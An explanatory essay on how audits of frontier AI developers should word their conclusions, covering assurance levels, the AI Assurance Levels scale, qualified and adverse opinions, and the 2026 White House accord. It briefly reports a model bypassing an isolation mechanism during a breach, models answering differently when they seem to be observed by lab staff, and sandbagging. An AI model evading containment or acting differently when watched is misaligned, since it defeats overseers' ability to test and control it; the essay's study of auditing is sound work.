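# How third-party audits of AI systems should state their conclusions

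## What an audit opinion is and who relies on it

An audit opinion is an independent auditor's formal conclusion on whether something meets stated criteria. The most familiar example is in a company's annual accounts, where an accounting firm states in a page or two whether the figures give a fair picture of the business. AI developers will soon receive audit opinions too. Several US states and the largest developers want outsiders to examine and report on the safeguards around the most capable ("frontier") models. These audits can take months, but many of the people who act on the results will read little more than the conclusion.

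An audit has three parties: the auditor, the auditee and the reader. The auditee is the company whose system, claims or practices the auditor examines. The reader has to make a decision without having seen the evidence, and usually could not get it. *External audit*, a page by the World Health Organization (WHO), describes one such arrangement. The Health Assembly, where WHO's member states sit, appoints the Auditor-General of one member state, who heads its national audit office, as External Auditor. The Assembly then receives the auditor's opinion on WHO's annual financial statements. WHO is therefore the auditee, and the Assembly is the reader and also chooses the auditor. The AI developers described below are auditees that will choose their own auditors.

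An audit involves a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose the subject matter is the controls meant to keep a model off the open internet while its developer tests it. The criteria are what those controls must achieve, such as preventing every test run from reaching an outside machine. The evidence might be logs, interviews with staff and the auditor's attempts to get past the controls. In the conclusion, the auditor states whether the evidence shows that the controls meet the criteria.

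Such controls do fail. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An auditor who had read only the design documents could have confirmed that the mechanism existed but would have needed a different kind of evidence to determine whether it worked.

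Of the four ingredients, the criteria are the easiest to leave out. "This model is safe" is not an opinion until the auditor states which uses and users it covers and what standard of safety applies. Without those criteria, two honest auditors can look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### Tests, certificates and ratings

Three other products look like audit opinions and often come with them. One is a capability test, which measures what a model can do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. A score of 40 per cent may be alarming or irrelevant, depending on criteria that someone else has to supply. An auditor can use the score as evidence, but publishing it does not mean the developer has had an audit.

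A certificate records only a favourable conclusion, without its exceptions or doubts, and is usually valid for a fixed period. A company that fails gets no certificate, so outsiders cannot tell it from a company that never applied. A rating places its subject on a scale beside others and is often a forecast. A credit rating, for example, is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default. Unlike an auditor who needs internal logs, a rater can work from public information and without the subject's consent.

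Providers sell these together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and AIUC, a startup with its own standard for AI audits, called AIUC-1. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters, with certification against AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting of AI agents. A developer who buys the package receives an opinion, a certificate and regular test results. Of the three, only the certificate fits on a web page, and it contains the least information. According to Deutscher, AIUC wrote the standard with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 firms, so likely auditees and likely customers both helped shape the criteria for certification.

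### What the auditor found, and how sure the auditor is

Every opinion answers two questions that readers often merge. What did the auditor find? And how sure is the auditor?

Suppose an auditor spends four months inside a developer, with free access to its logs and staff, trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon. The safeguards fail repeatedly, so the finding is bad, and the auditor is very sure of it. Another auditor spends a week reading a different developer's policy documents and sees nothing wrong. That finding is good, but little evidence supports it. If the reports are labeled "high" and "low" to show how confident each auditor is, a hurried reader will think the first developer is the safer one.

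Accountants call the amount of evidence behind a conclusion the assurance level. The higher the level, the more readers can rely on the conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. The AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale from January 2026, also measure only the rigour behind a conclusion.

In the United States, an accounting firm audits a public company's annual accounts but only reviews its quarterly figures. A review involves much less work than an audit and leads to a more guarded conclusion. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a guide to new state laws from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, blurs this distinction. It uses the quarterly filings of Apple and IBM as its example of figures that markets can trust because accounting firms sign off on them.

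A hypothetical example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers have inadequate safeguards. A thorough audit catches 95 per cent of them, and a quick review catches half. Both wrongly fault 5 per cent of the developers with adequate safeguards.

| | Developers that pass | Of these, inadequate | Developers that fail | Of these, inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough audit | 680 | 15 (about 2%) | 320 | 285 (about 89%) |
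| Quick review | 815 | 150 (about 18%) | 185 | 150 (about 81%) |

A reader who began with a 30 per cent suspicion that the safeguards were inadequate can nearly drop it after a favourable conclusion from the thorough audit. After the same conclusion from the quick review, the reader should still put the chance at almost one in five. The weight of an unfavourable conclusion depends far less on the effort behind it, provided the quick reviewer raises few false alarms, because a hole in the safeguards counts against them however quickly it is found. The reader therefore most needs to know the assurance level when the conclusion is favourable, which is when the auditee has the least reason to draw attention to it.

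### The readers and their decisions

A regulator reads an opinion to decide whether to demand more information, order a change, impose a penalty or leave the company alone. If the company contests an order, the regulator will need to point to a specific failure to meet a specific legal requirement. A low overall grade is a reason to investigate further, but it gives the regulator little to put in the order. Regulators also have to compare developers, which is harder without common standards. Desai points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, leaving regulators and businesses unsure how much confidence either deserves.

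Customers decide whether to buy a system and for which uses, but they tend to know the least because they see only what the vendor chooses to pass on. Desai says an executive choosing an AI vendor should find out who the assessors were, how well qualified they were, which safeguards they examined, and what fell outside their work. Omitting the last of these does the most damage. If the auditor examined only the defences against hacking, a hospital that buys the model to summarise patient notes has learned almost nothing about the risk it cares about, and may well believe that the audit covered it.

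An insurer decides what to charge for covering the developer or its customers. Of the four readers, only the insurer can act on small differences, because it can change a premium by a few per cent, while a regulator or a board faces something closer to a yes-or-no decision. When the evidence is thin, an insurer can also charge more instead of refusing cover. A grade or number that means the same thing for every client helps an insurer most, because it can then compare the grades with the claims it pays over the years.

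The auditee's board decides whether to release a model, hold it back or release it with restrictions. The exact form of the opinion matters less to the board than to outsiders, since the board can question the auditor directly. Timing matters far more to the board, because an opinion that arrives a month after release is too late for its decision, though it may still be useful to the regulator and the insurer. The board also has the strongest interest in a favorable opinion, because delaying a release costs the company money.

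These four readers would set different thresholds for acceptable risk. A regulator may need to step in at a level of risk that an insurer would willingly cover. An auditor who writes only "pass" has therefore chosen one threshold for everybody, and readers can't tell whose it is unless the report states the criteria.

### The White House accord

Six companies are about to commission opinions of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A Semafor report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force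 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding".

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's wording. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. First, it sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives the reports.

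That wording gives the auditor a question to answer but doesn't prescribe the form of the answer. It doesn't list permitted verdicts, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for auditors of large online platforms, or set a required level of assurance. Because the signatories wrote "auditor or evaluator", a company could arguably meet the commitment with capability tests and no opinion.

Accountants who examine controls ask whether the design suits its purpose and, separately, whether the controls operated as designed. An opinion that a safeguard is "operating as intended" covers only the second question, and the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends its filter to stop only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, and the filter does so reliably, an auditor could truthfully give a clean opinion (one without reservations) on a safeguard that any competent attacker would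 get past.

The signatories say the four layers will give confidence to each company, its customers and the public, but they name only the board committee as a recipient of the external auditor's report. Customers and the public would have to rely on whatever the company decides to release.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from strict rules on who may do the work. That is a reason to be careful about the proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications for assessors and independent review of their quality. But the gap is real, as the wording of the external auditor's task shows.

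*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

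The order of these dates is awkward because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that an auditor would naturally use to judge the controls. Those standards are internal, so each company can write its own. An auditor hired early could help by pressing for standards specific enough to test. But an auditor that helps write them will later be reviewing its own work, and Desai warns that a firm that helped design the controls under review deserves scrutiny for that reason. A contract signed in December may also settle the scope and the fee before anyone knows what there is to check.

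### State and federal law

The signatories accepted that law might follow, and in some states it has. Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition, the act also covers access, retention and publication, on which auditors and auditees can easily disagree. Developers must also write, publish and annually update a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so an auditor who judges a developer against that framework is again using criteria the developer partly wrote. In California, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a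 legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which could lead to a bill early in 2027. The Coalition, which offered input on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, describes rules on who may audit, how often, and what happens to the results, but mentions none on which verdicts an auditor may give or how much evidence each requires. California's working groups could still write such rules. In Congress, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, opens with a title on frontier AI governance, but no federal law yet requires a frontier developer to obtain an audit opinion.

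## Assurance levels: how much work stands behind a conclusion

Lawmakers have begun to require AI audits, apparently without specifying how much evidence a conclusion needs. Accountants settled this for their own work by defining two levels of assurance and specific wording for the conclusion at each level. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out both. It covers assurance on almost anything except past financial figures, including whether a company complies with a law or whether its controls work. AI specialists who aren't accountants can use it too, if their ethical rules and quality control are at least as demanding as an accounting firm's.

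### Reasonable and limited assurance

To give reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". This risk covers only wrong conclusions given when something material is amiss, not the risk of faulting a company that did nothing wrong. For limited assurance, the auditor may stop earlier and accept a higher risk, as long as the result still adds meaningfully to readers' confidence. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, notes that the risk never falls to zero, so neither level is a guarantee.

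Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the kind of work required as well as the amount. To give limited assurance on the controls meant to keep a model off the open internet during testing, an auditor might mostly interview staff and look for unusual changes in the quarterly totals of blocked connections. If one quarter looked strange, a plausible explanation from the engineers could be enough. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would normally test the controls, examine more of the runs and look for evidence from outside the company. The auditor would also work out beforehand what the logs should show, precisely enough to reveal a discrepancy.

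An auditor giving reasonable assurance states a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the controls kept every test run off the internet, in all material respects." An auditor giving limited assurance states a negative one, such as "Nothing we came across makes us believe that the controls failed to keep every test run off the internet, in all material respects." The double negative is awkward but honest, because it commits the auditor to less. However, an auditor who hardly looked could truthfully write the same sentence, so the IAASB requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

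Readers need that summary because limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above the point where the gain in readers' confidence is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB adds that auditors usually can't quantify the level they plan to reach. Limited assurance reports on two developers may therefore use identical wording but rest on very different amounts of work.

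The IAASB also accepts that a mistake can be so harmful to readers that only reasonable assurance is meaningful to them. This seems to apply to safeguards against a catastrophe. But the standard allows separate conclusions on separate aspects, each at its own level, so an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer carried out its release checks and only limited assurance that its biological safeguards would hold against an expert. The newer international standard for sustainability reports keeps both levels, according to ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a briefing from Kenya's accountancy institute.

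### What a clean result is worth

Financial auditors often plan their work with a simple formula, the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. The auditor can change only detection risk, by doing more or better work.

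Suppose inherent risk is 50 per cent and control risk is 40 per cent. Multiplying them gives a 20 per cent chance that a serious flaw remains when the audit begins. Audit risk is then 5 per cent if the auditor would miss a quarter of such flaws, and 15 per cent if the auditor would miss three quarters.

The IAASB names the same three components but treats weighing them as a matter of judgment, "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". It also warns that control risk is a less useful idea when the audit concerns the effectiveness of a control, which is what external auditors examine under the White House accord. An auditor examining a filter can't assume that the filter has removed most of the problems, and can rely on the company's internal checks of it only after testing those checks too. Without the 40 per cent factor for control risk, the audit that misses a quarter of flaws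 has an audit risk of 12.5 per cent instead of 5.

Audit risk is the chance, before anyone knows the result, that a flaw exists and the auditor misses it. A reader who holds a clean opinion needs a slightly different number, which is how often clean opinions are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious flaw and auditors never raise a false alarm. If the audits catch half of the flaws, 90 developers get a clean opinion and 10 of those, or about 11 per cent, have a flaw. If the audits catch 90 per cent, 82 developers get a clean opinion and 2 of those, or about 2.4 per cent, have a flaw.

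The likelihood of a serious flaw before the audit matters as much as the quality of the audit. If 60 of the 100 developers had a serious flaw, a clean result from the better audit would still leave a 13 per cent chance of one, which is higher than the chance the weaker audit left in the original group. An assurance level that is enough for a developer with a long, good record may be too low for a newcomer, or for an established company that has just had a breach.

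With AI, the auditor may not know the detection risk even roughly, because a model, unlike a set of accounts, may change while the auditor examines it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, and their reasoning grew longer and more critical. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models' reasoning no longer does.

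More hours of the same testing won't remove that problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replied that reviewing random interactions would not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, so an auditor who claims to catch 90 per cent of flaws is guessing at the figure.

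### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, are an attempt to apply the accountants' idea to frontier developers. They came out in January 2026 with the launch of AVERI, a research institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the auditor itself. Each level requires more time, deeper access and more independence than the one below. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope from AAL-2 upward as the broadest yet proposed, to its authors' knowledge.

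| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its programming interface (API), plus some internal information | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
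| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside key systems, internal records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Deception that reaches the monitoring equipment; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
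| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited number of attempts to defeat the safeguards, reads the documents it receives and interviews key staff. The team can catch dangerous behaviour that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but it accepts most of what the company says without checking it. The sample conclusion for this level, worded in a negative form familiar to accountants, is that three weeks of testing through the API produced "no evidence" that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

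An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, removes the model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, and looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The auditor also confirms that the audited model is the one the public uses, and compares release records with what staff say happened. This work can expose negligence, selective reporting of favourable results, and policies that nobody follows. The sample conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure for one deployment.

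At AAL-3, several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, can examine everything the company does. They follow major decisions as they happen and track computing use closely enough to notice a large training run that the company never mentioned. In the sample conclusion, they report that they can see all major runs and that the computing records rule out undisclosed ones above an agreed size.

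AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties and is meant to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. Separate teams with no shared dependencies check one another's work, specialists take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn bounties. In the sample conclusion, the auditor confirms that a developer kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning a model for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Its intended uses include checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

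The most useful part of the scale is its description of what a reader must take on trust. At AAL-2, the reader must believe that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. At AAL-3, the reader must believe that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is both honest and competent. A regulator who suspects a developer of hiding a training run can see from these assumptions, but not from the word "moderate", that a clean AAL-2 opinion does little to rule that out, however good the auditor is.

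The sample conclusions are less helpful because each makes a different claim. One concerns cyberattacks, another a release procedure, another training runs, and another fine-tuning, so readers can't see what the extra work at each level adds. Using the same claim at every level would be clearer. For example, if the claim is that a developer follows its own release procedure, an AAL-1 auditor might report that nothing in the documents suggested otherwise. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the developer followed the procedure for one release, and an AAL-3 auditor could confirm this for every major release that year. An AAL-4 auditor could add that the company had no practical way to fake the records.

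The designers attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates, but even several million dollars a year is small for the companies that signed the accord. Access and skilled people are harder to get than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

The designers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Their timetable for AAL-2 now looks optimistic. It depended on better protection for trade secrets and on standard methods, yet Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. The same month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI,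 noted that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which amounts to AAL-1 access.

There is also little evidence that auditors declare an AAL themselves. The scale's designers later classed a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, as one of the first AAL-1 audits. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to identify the assurance level in their reports. Readers would learn more from an AAL if auditors also stated it in their reports and chose it before they knew the result.

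Some developers are offering access that goes beyond AAL-1. GovAI recommends giving evaluators employee-like access, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Even full employee-level access would not meet AAL-3, which also requires that assessors have the authority to investigate any part of the company and that someone other than the company pays them.

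Auditors who spend years inside a company may come to like the people there, a drawback of long engagements that is easy to overlook on a scale of rising assurance levels. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors with staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Accountants' ethical rules list familiarity as a threat to independence for the same reason. Although more time on site makes auditors less likely to miss flaws, it may also make them more willing to excuse the ones they find. AAL-3 partly addresses this by using several auditors and a separate body that can inspect the audit itself.

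### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about a system and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. This happens when a reader or the auditor treats a true finding about one part as a finding about the whole, a mistake known in the AAL framework as an abstraction error. Higher AALs are meant to rule out more of these errors.

An audit of only a developer's best-known product gives little assurance about the developer as a whole. The developer may have dozens of models in use, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with far wider permissions than the public chatbot. Suppose a company runs five systems, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is about 67 per cent. If a rigorous audit that catches 90 per cent of flaws finds none in the flagship, the flagship's risk drops to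 2.4 per cent, but the company's drops only to about 60 per cent. Real systems share staff and methods, so a clean result for one is some evidence about the others, but not nearly enough to bring the company's risk down to the flagship's.

Changes in setup cause similar problems. A model can stay the same while its developer gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or routes some users to a different version, and an audit of the old configuration then no longer describes the system in use. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software chains many of its actions together. A company can also guard its public interface well but leave the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards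 the auditor tested.

Research on AI audits offers limited help so far. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, finds that more than 66 per cent of these "audits" are concepts or proposals. Many use existing evaluation tools to collect evidence about individual components, and the review concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

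The designers' remedy is to make the company the main unit of audit. That seems right for a regulator or an insurer covering the developer. But for a hospital buying one product, a favourable conclusion about the company could hide a problem in the system it uses. A favourable conclusion about one system could also mislead readers about the company as a whole. An auditor can prevent both errors by naming the systems examined and the systems left out in the same sentence as the conclusion.

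Access to people may help auditors discover what they would otherwise miss. Chiodo says that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need to talk to staff. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets baseline conditions for independence, access and transparency. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that it doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people who built the system. An evaluator could fully meet AEF-1 and never learn that a riskier internal model exists.

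### The Common Criteria and the misreading of levels

Buyers of security products have used a similar scale since the late 1990s. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A document called the security target sets out the developer's claims about what the product protects against, and a laboratory checks those claims at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. At EAL1 the laboratory tests the product's functions. By EAL4 it also examines the detailed design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal, mathematical account of the design. A higher level means the laboratory checked the claims more thoroughly, but the claims themselves may still be of little use to a buyer.

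Buyers and vendors nevertheless often treated the EAL number as a grade for security. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002, against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The next year, the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 machines across the internet. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who took EAL4 to mean "secure against the internet" had misread it.

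The mistake was understandable, because higher levels also require the laboratory to consider more capable attackers, so the number is partly related to security. Buyers also see an EAL only on products that passed. The American scheme later replaced the levels with detailed requirements for each type of product. Since 2014 the participating countries have generally recognised one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless a jointly written set of requirements covers the product.

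The AALs have one clear advantage over this scheme. An auditor can reach a damning conclusion at AAL-3, as the designers themselves state. But they also expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes, and all four of their sample conclusions are favourable. If most published reports are favourable too, readers will see "high assurance" almost only beside good news and will learn to treat it as praise. They might be right for a while, since a developer with poor safeguards has little reason to volunteer for a thorough audit. That would change once a law required AAL-2 of every large developer, because careless companies would then have AAL-2 reports as well.

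The names make this worse, because "very high assurance" sounds like praise for the company and "limited assurance" sounds like criticism of it. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article on AVERI's launch, correctly explains that the levels measure the auditor's confidence, but a badge on a company's website has no room for that explanation. The abbreviation AAL is also ambiguous, since someone else had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and in computer security AAL stands for Authenticator Assurance Level.

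Another option is to let the level reflect the result as well as the work. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does this for individual safeguards. At L0 a safeguard exists, and at L1 someone has reviewed its design. It reaches L2 when its measured performance meets thresholds fixed in advance, and L3 when an independent party has verified that evidence. Readers can treat these levels roughly as grades, because a higher level is better news. The drawback is that L1 can describe either a safeguard that nobody has measured or one that somebody measured and found too weak, and a customer would want to know which.

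A single AAL also combines time, access, scope and independence, which don't always vary together. An auditor who had full access to one system for three weeks doesn't fit any of the four levels well. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes reporting an audit's independence as three separate grades, one for each question in its title. According to the paper, ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard on who may certify AI management systems, addresses only who does the audit. Three grades take longer to read than one, but a buyer or insurer comparing two audits could see where they differ.

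## Clean, qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

An auditor at any assurance level still has to choose a verdict. Financial auditors have four options, and a short rule determines which one applies. The international version of the rule is in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, and the American version is in *AS 3105*, from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Both standards cover financial statements, but ISAE 3000 gives auditors of controls and legal compliance the same four options.

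### The decision rule

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds nothing material wrong gives a clean opinion. Otherwise, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found a material problem or failed to get evidence that might have revealed one, and on whether the effect, or possible effect, is confined or pervasive.

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a problem | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
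| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Under ISA 705, a single error can be enough for an adverse opinion if it is pervasive. An error is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, sits in one item that makes up a large share of them, or concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts at all.

An auditor can qualify an opinion because of a known fault or because evidence is missing, and the wording shows which. The auditor writes "except for the effects" of the matter if there is a fault, and "except for the possible effects" if evidence is missing. The PCAOB requires the word "except" or "exception" and rejects "subject to" as too weak. It also forbids "except for the limitation on our work", because the exception has to concern what may be wrong with the accounts.

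Other rules stop auditors from softening bad news. An auditor who knows of a material fault may not use a disclaimer to avoid reporting it. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who disclaims must leave out the list of procedures performed, since a long list could overshadow the refusal to conclude. Under both standards, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the whole may not give a clean opinion on one part in the same report.

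### Three failures at a developer

Suppose a developer publishes five safety commitments, on securing model weights, testing for dangerous abilities, releasing models, reporting incidents and keeping test runs off the internet. An auditor is to give reasonable assurance on whether the developer met them over a year.

In one version of the audit, the only failure is that any employee could download the weights of one older model for 11 days, although the commitment restricts access to a short list of names. The logs are complete and record no such download by anyone off the list. The lapse is material because the company could never have recalled a stolen copy, but it affected only one model, and the controls on the other models worked. The auditor should therefore give a qualified opinion: "Except for the effects of the matter described below, the company met its commitments in all material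 respects." If the logs for those 11 days were missing, the auditor would have to write "possible effects" instead. If the fault had been in the login system that protects every model, an adverse opinion might be right, even though the company would still have broken only one commitment.

In another version, the developer has promised not to release a model until its safety committee has reviewed the test results. It released eight models during the year, and the committee reviewed the results for none of them. The opinion should be adverse, even though the company broke only one of its five commitments. Testing for dangerous abilities protects the public only if somebody looks at the results before release, so ignoring the release rule undermines the testing commitment too. Counting broken commitments is a poor way to judge pervasiveness because safeguards depend on one another, whereas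 errors in accounts can mostly be added up. The adverse opinion would mean only that the company did not do what it said it would, not that any of the eight models was dangerous.

In a third version, the developer says it tested every model but refuses to hand over the test logs. Under ISA 705, the auditor must first ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence, such as repeating the tests. If that works, the auditor can still give a clean opinion. If it doesn't, and the missing logs concern one minor model, the auditor should give a qualified opinion.

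If the withheld logs cover every model, the auditor must withdraw where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim. The PCAOB states that auditors should ordinarily disclaim when a client significantly restricts the audit. Even if the refusal looks suspicious, the auditor can't give an adverse opinion, because the auditor hasn't shown that the company skipped the tests. Withdrawal would work poorly for a voluntary AI audit because outsiders might never learn that the audit had begun.

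### What counts as material for AI

All three verdicts assumed that the auditor could recognise a material failure. Financial auditors usually start from a sum of money. A common rule of thumb is 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, so at a company earning $200 million, errors become material at about $10 million. The PCAOB warns that auditors must also consider what an item means to the particular company and how far an error spreads. But financial auditors can at least add errors together, whereas an auditor of AI systems has no common unit for combining two unreviewed releases with a week of weak passwords.

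One way to measure materiality for AI is by expected harm, the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. This is the most principled option because it measures what readers care about, but nobody can estimate the chance well. Suppose theft of a model's weights would cause $10 billion of damage, and the auditor treats any expected harm above $1 million as material. If the 11-day lapse created a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft, the expected harm was $10 million and the auditor must qualify the opinion. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the expected harm was $100,000 and the opinion can be clean. Two competent auditors could easily differ by that much, and there is no long record of past thefts to check their estimates against.

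Another possible test is whether the company breached a stated commitment. An auditor can check this with far less guesswork, and the company has little basis to object to being held to its own words. However, the test rewards vague promises. A developer that promises to fix serious flaws within 24 hours and takes 30 has broken its word, while one that promises to fix them "promptly" and takes three weeks may not have. The test also gives a report filed a day late the same weight as a skipped safety review.

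Under the last candidate test, a failure is material if knowing about it would have led the company to delay, restrict or cancel a release. This comes closest to the accountants' idea that an error is material if it could change a reader's decision. But the result depends on who decides. A board determined to launch before a rival might not change its plans for any failure, in which case no failure would be material. The test also doesn't cover failures that don't involve a release, such as the theft of a model that the company uses only internally.

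Of the three, the release test seems the best starting point, provided the auditor asks what a reasonable outsider with the power to delay the release would have done. That test is still too vague to apply at the end of an audit, when the company is pressing for a clean opinion. The auditor should turn it into specific limits before the work starts and add limits for risks that don't depend on a release. The limit might be a single major model released without review for the release rule, and any period in which someone not on the list could download the weights for the rule on weights. Readers would then know what "material" meant, even if they thought the limits too strict or too lax.

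### Opinions under the EU's Digital Services Act

European law already requires some auditors to write such thresholds down. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and its Article 37 makes services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the conditions for these audits. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, charge a fee that depends on the result, or stay longer than ten consecutive years. The platform must give the auditor the access to data and premises it needs. The audit covers the platform's legal duties under one chapter of the act and any voluntary codes the platform has joined.

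The form of the answer comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance:

- "Positive": the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments": the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance, or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
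- "Negative": the platform did not comply.

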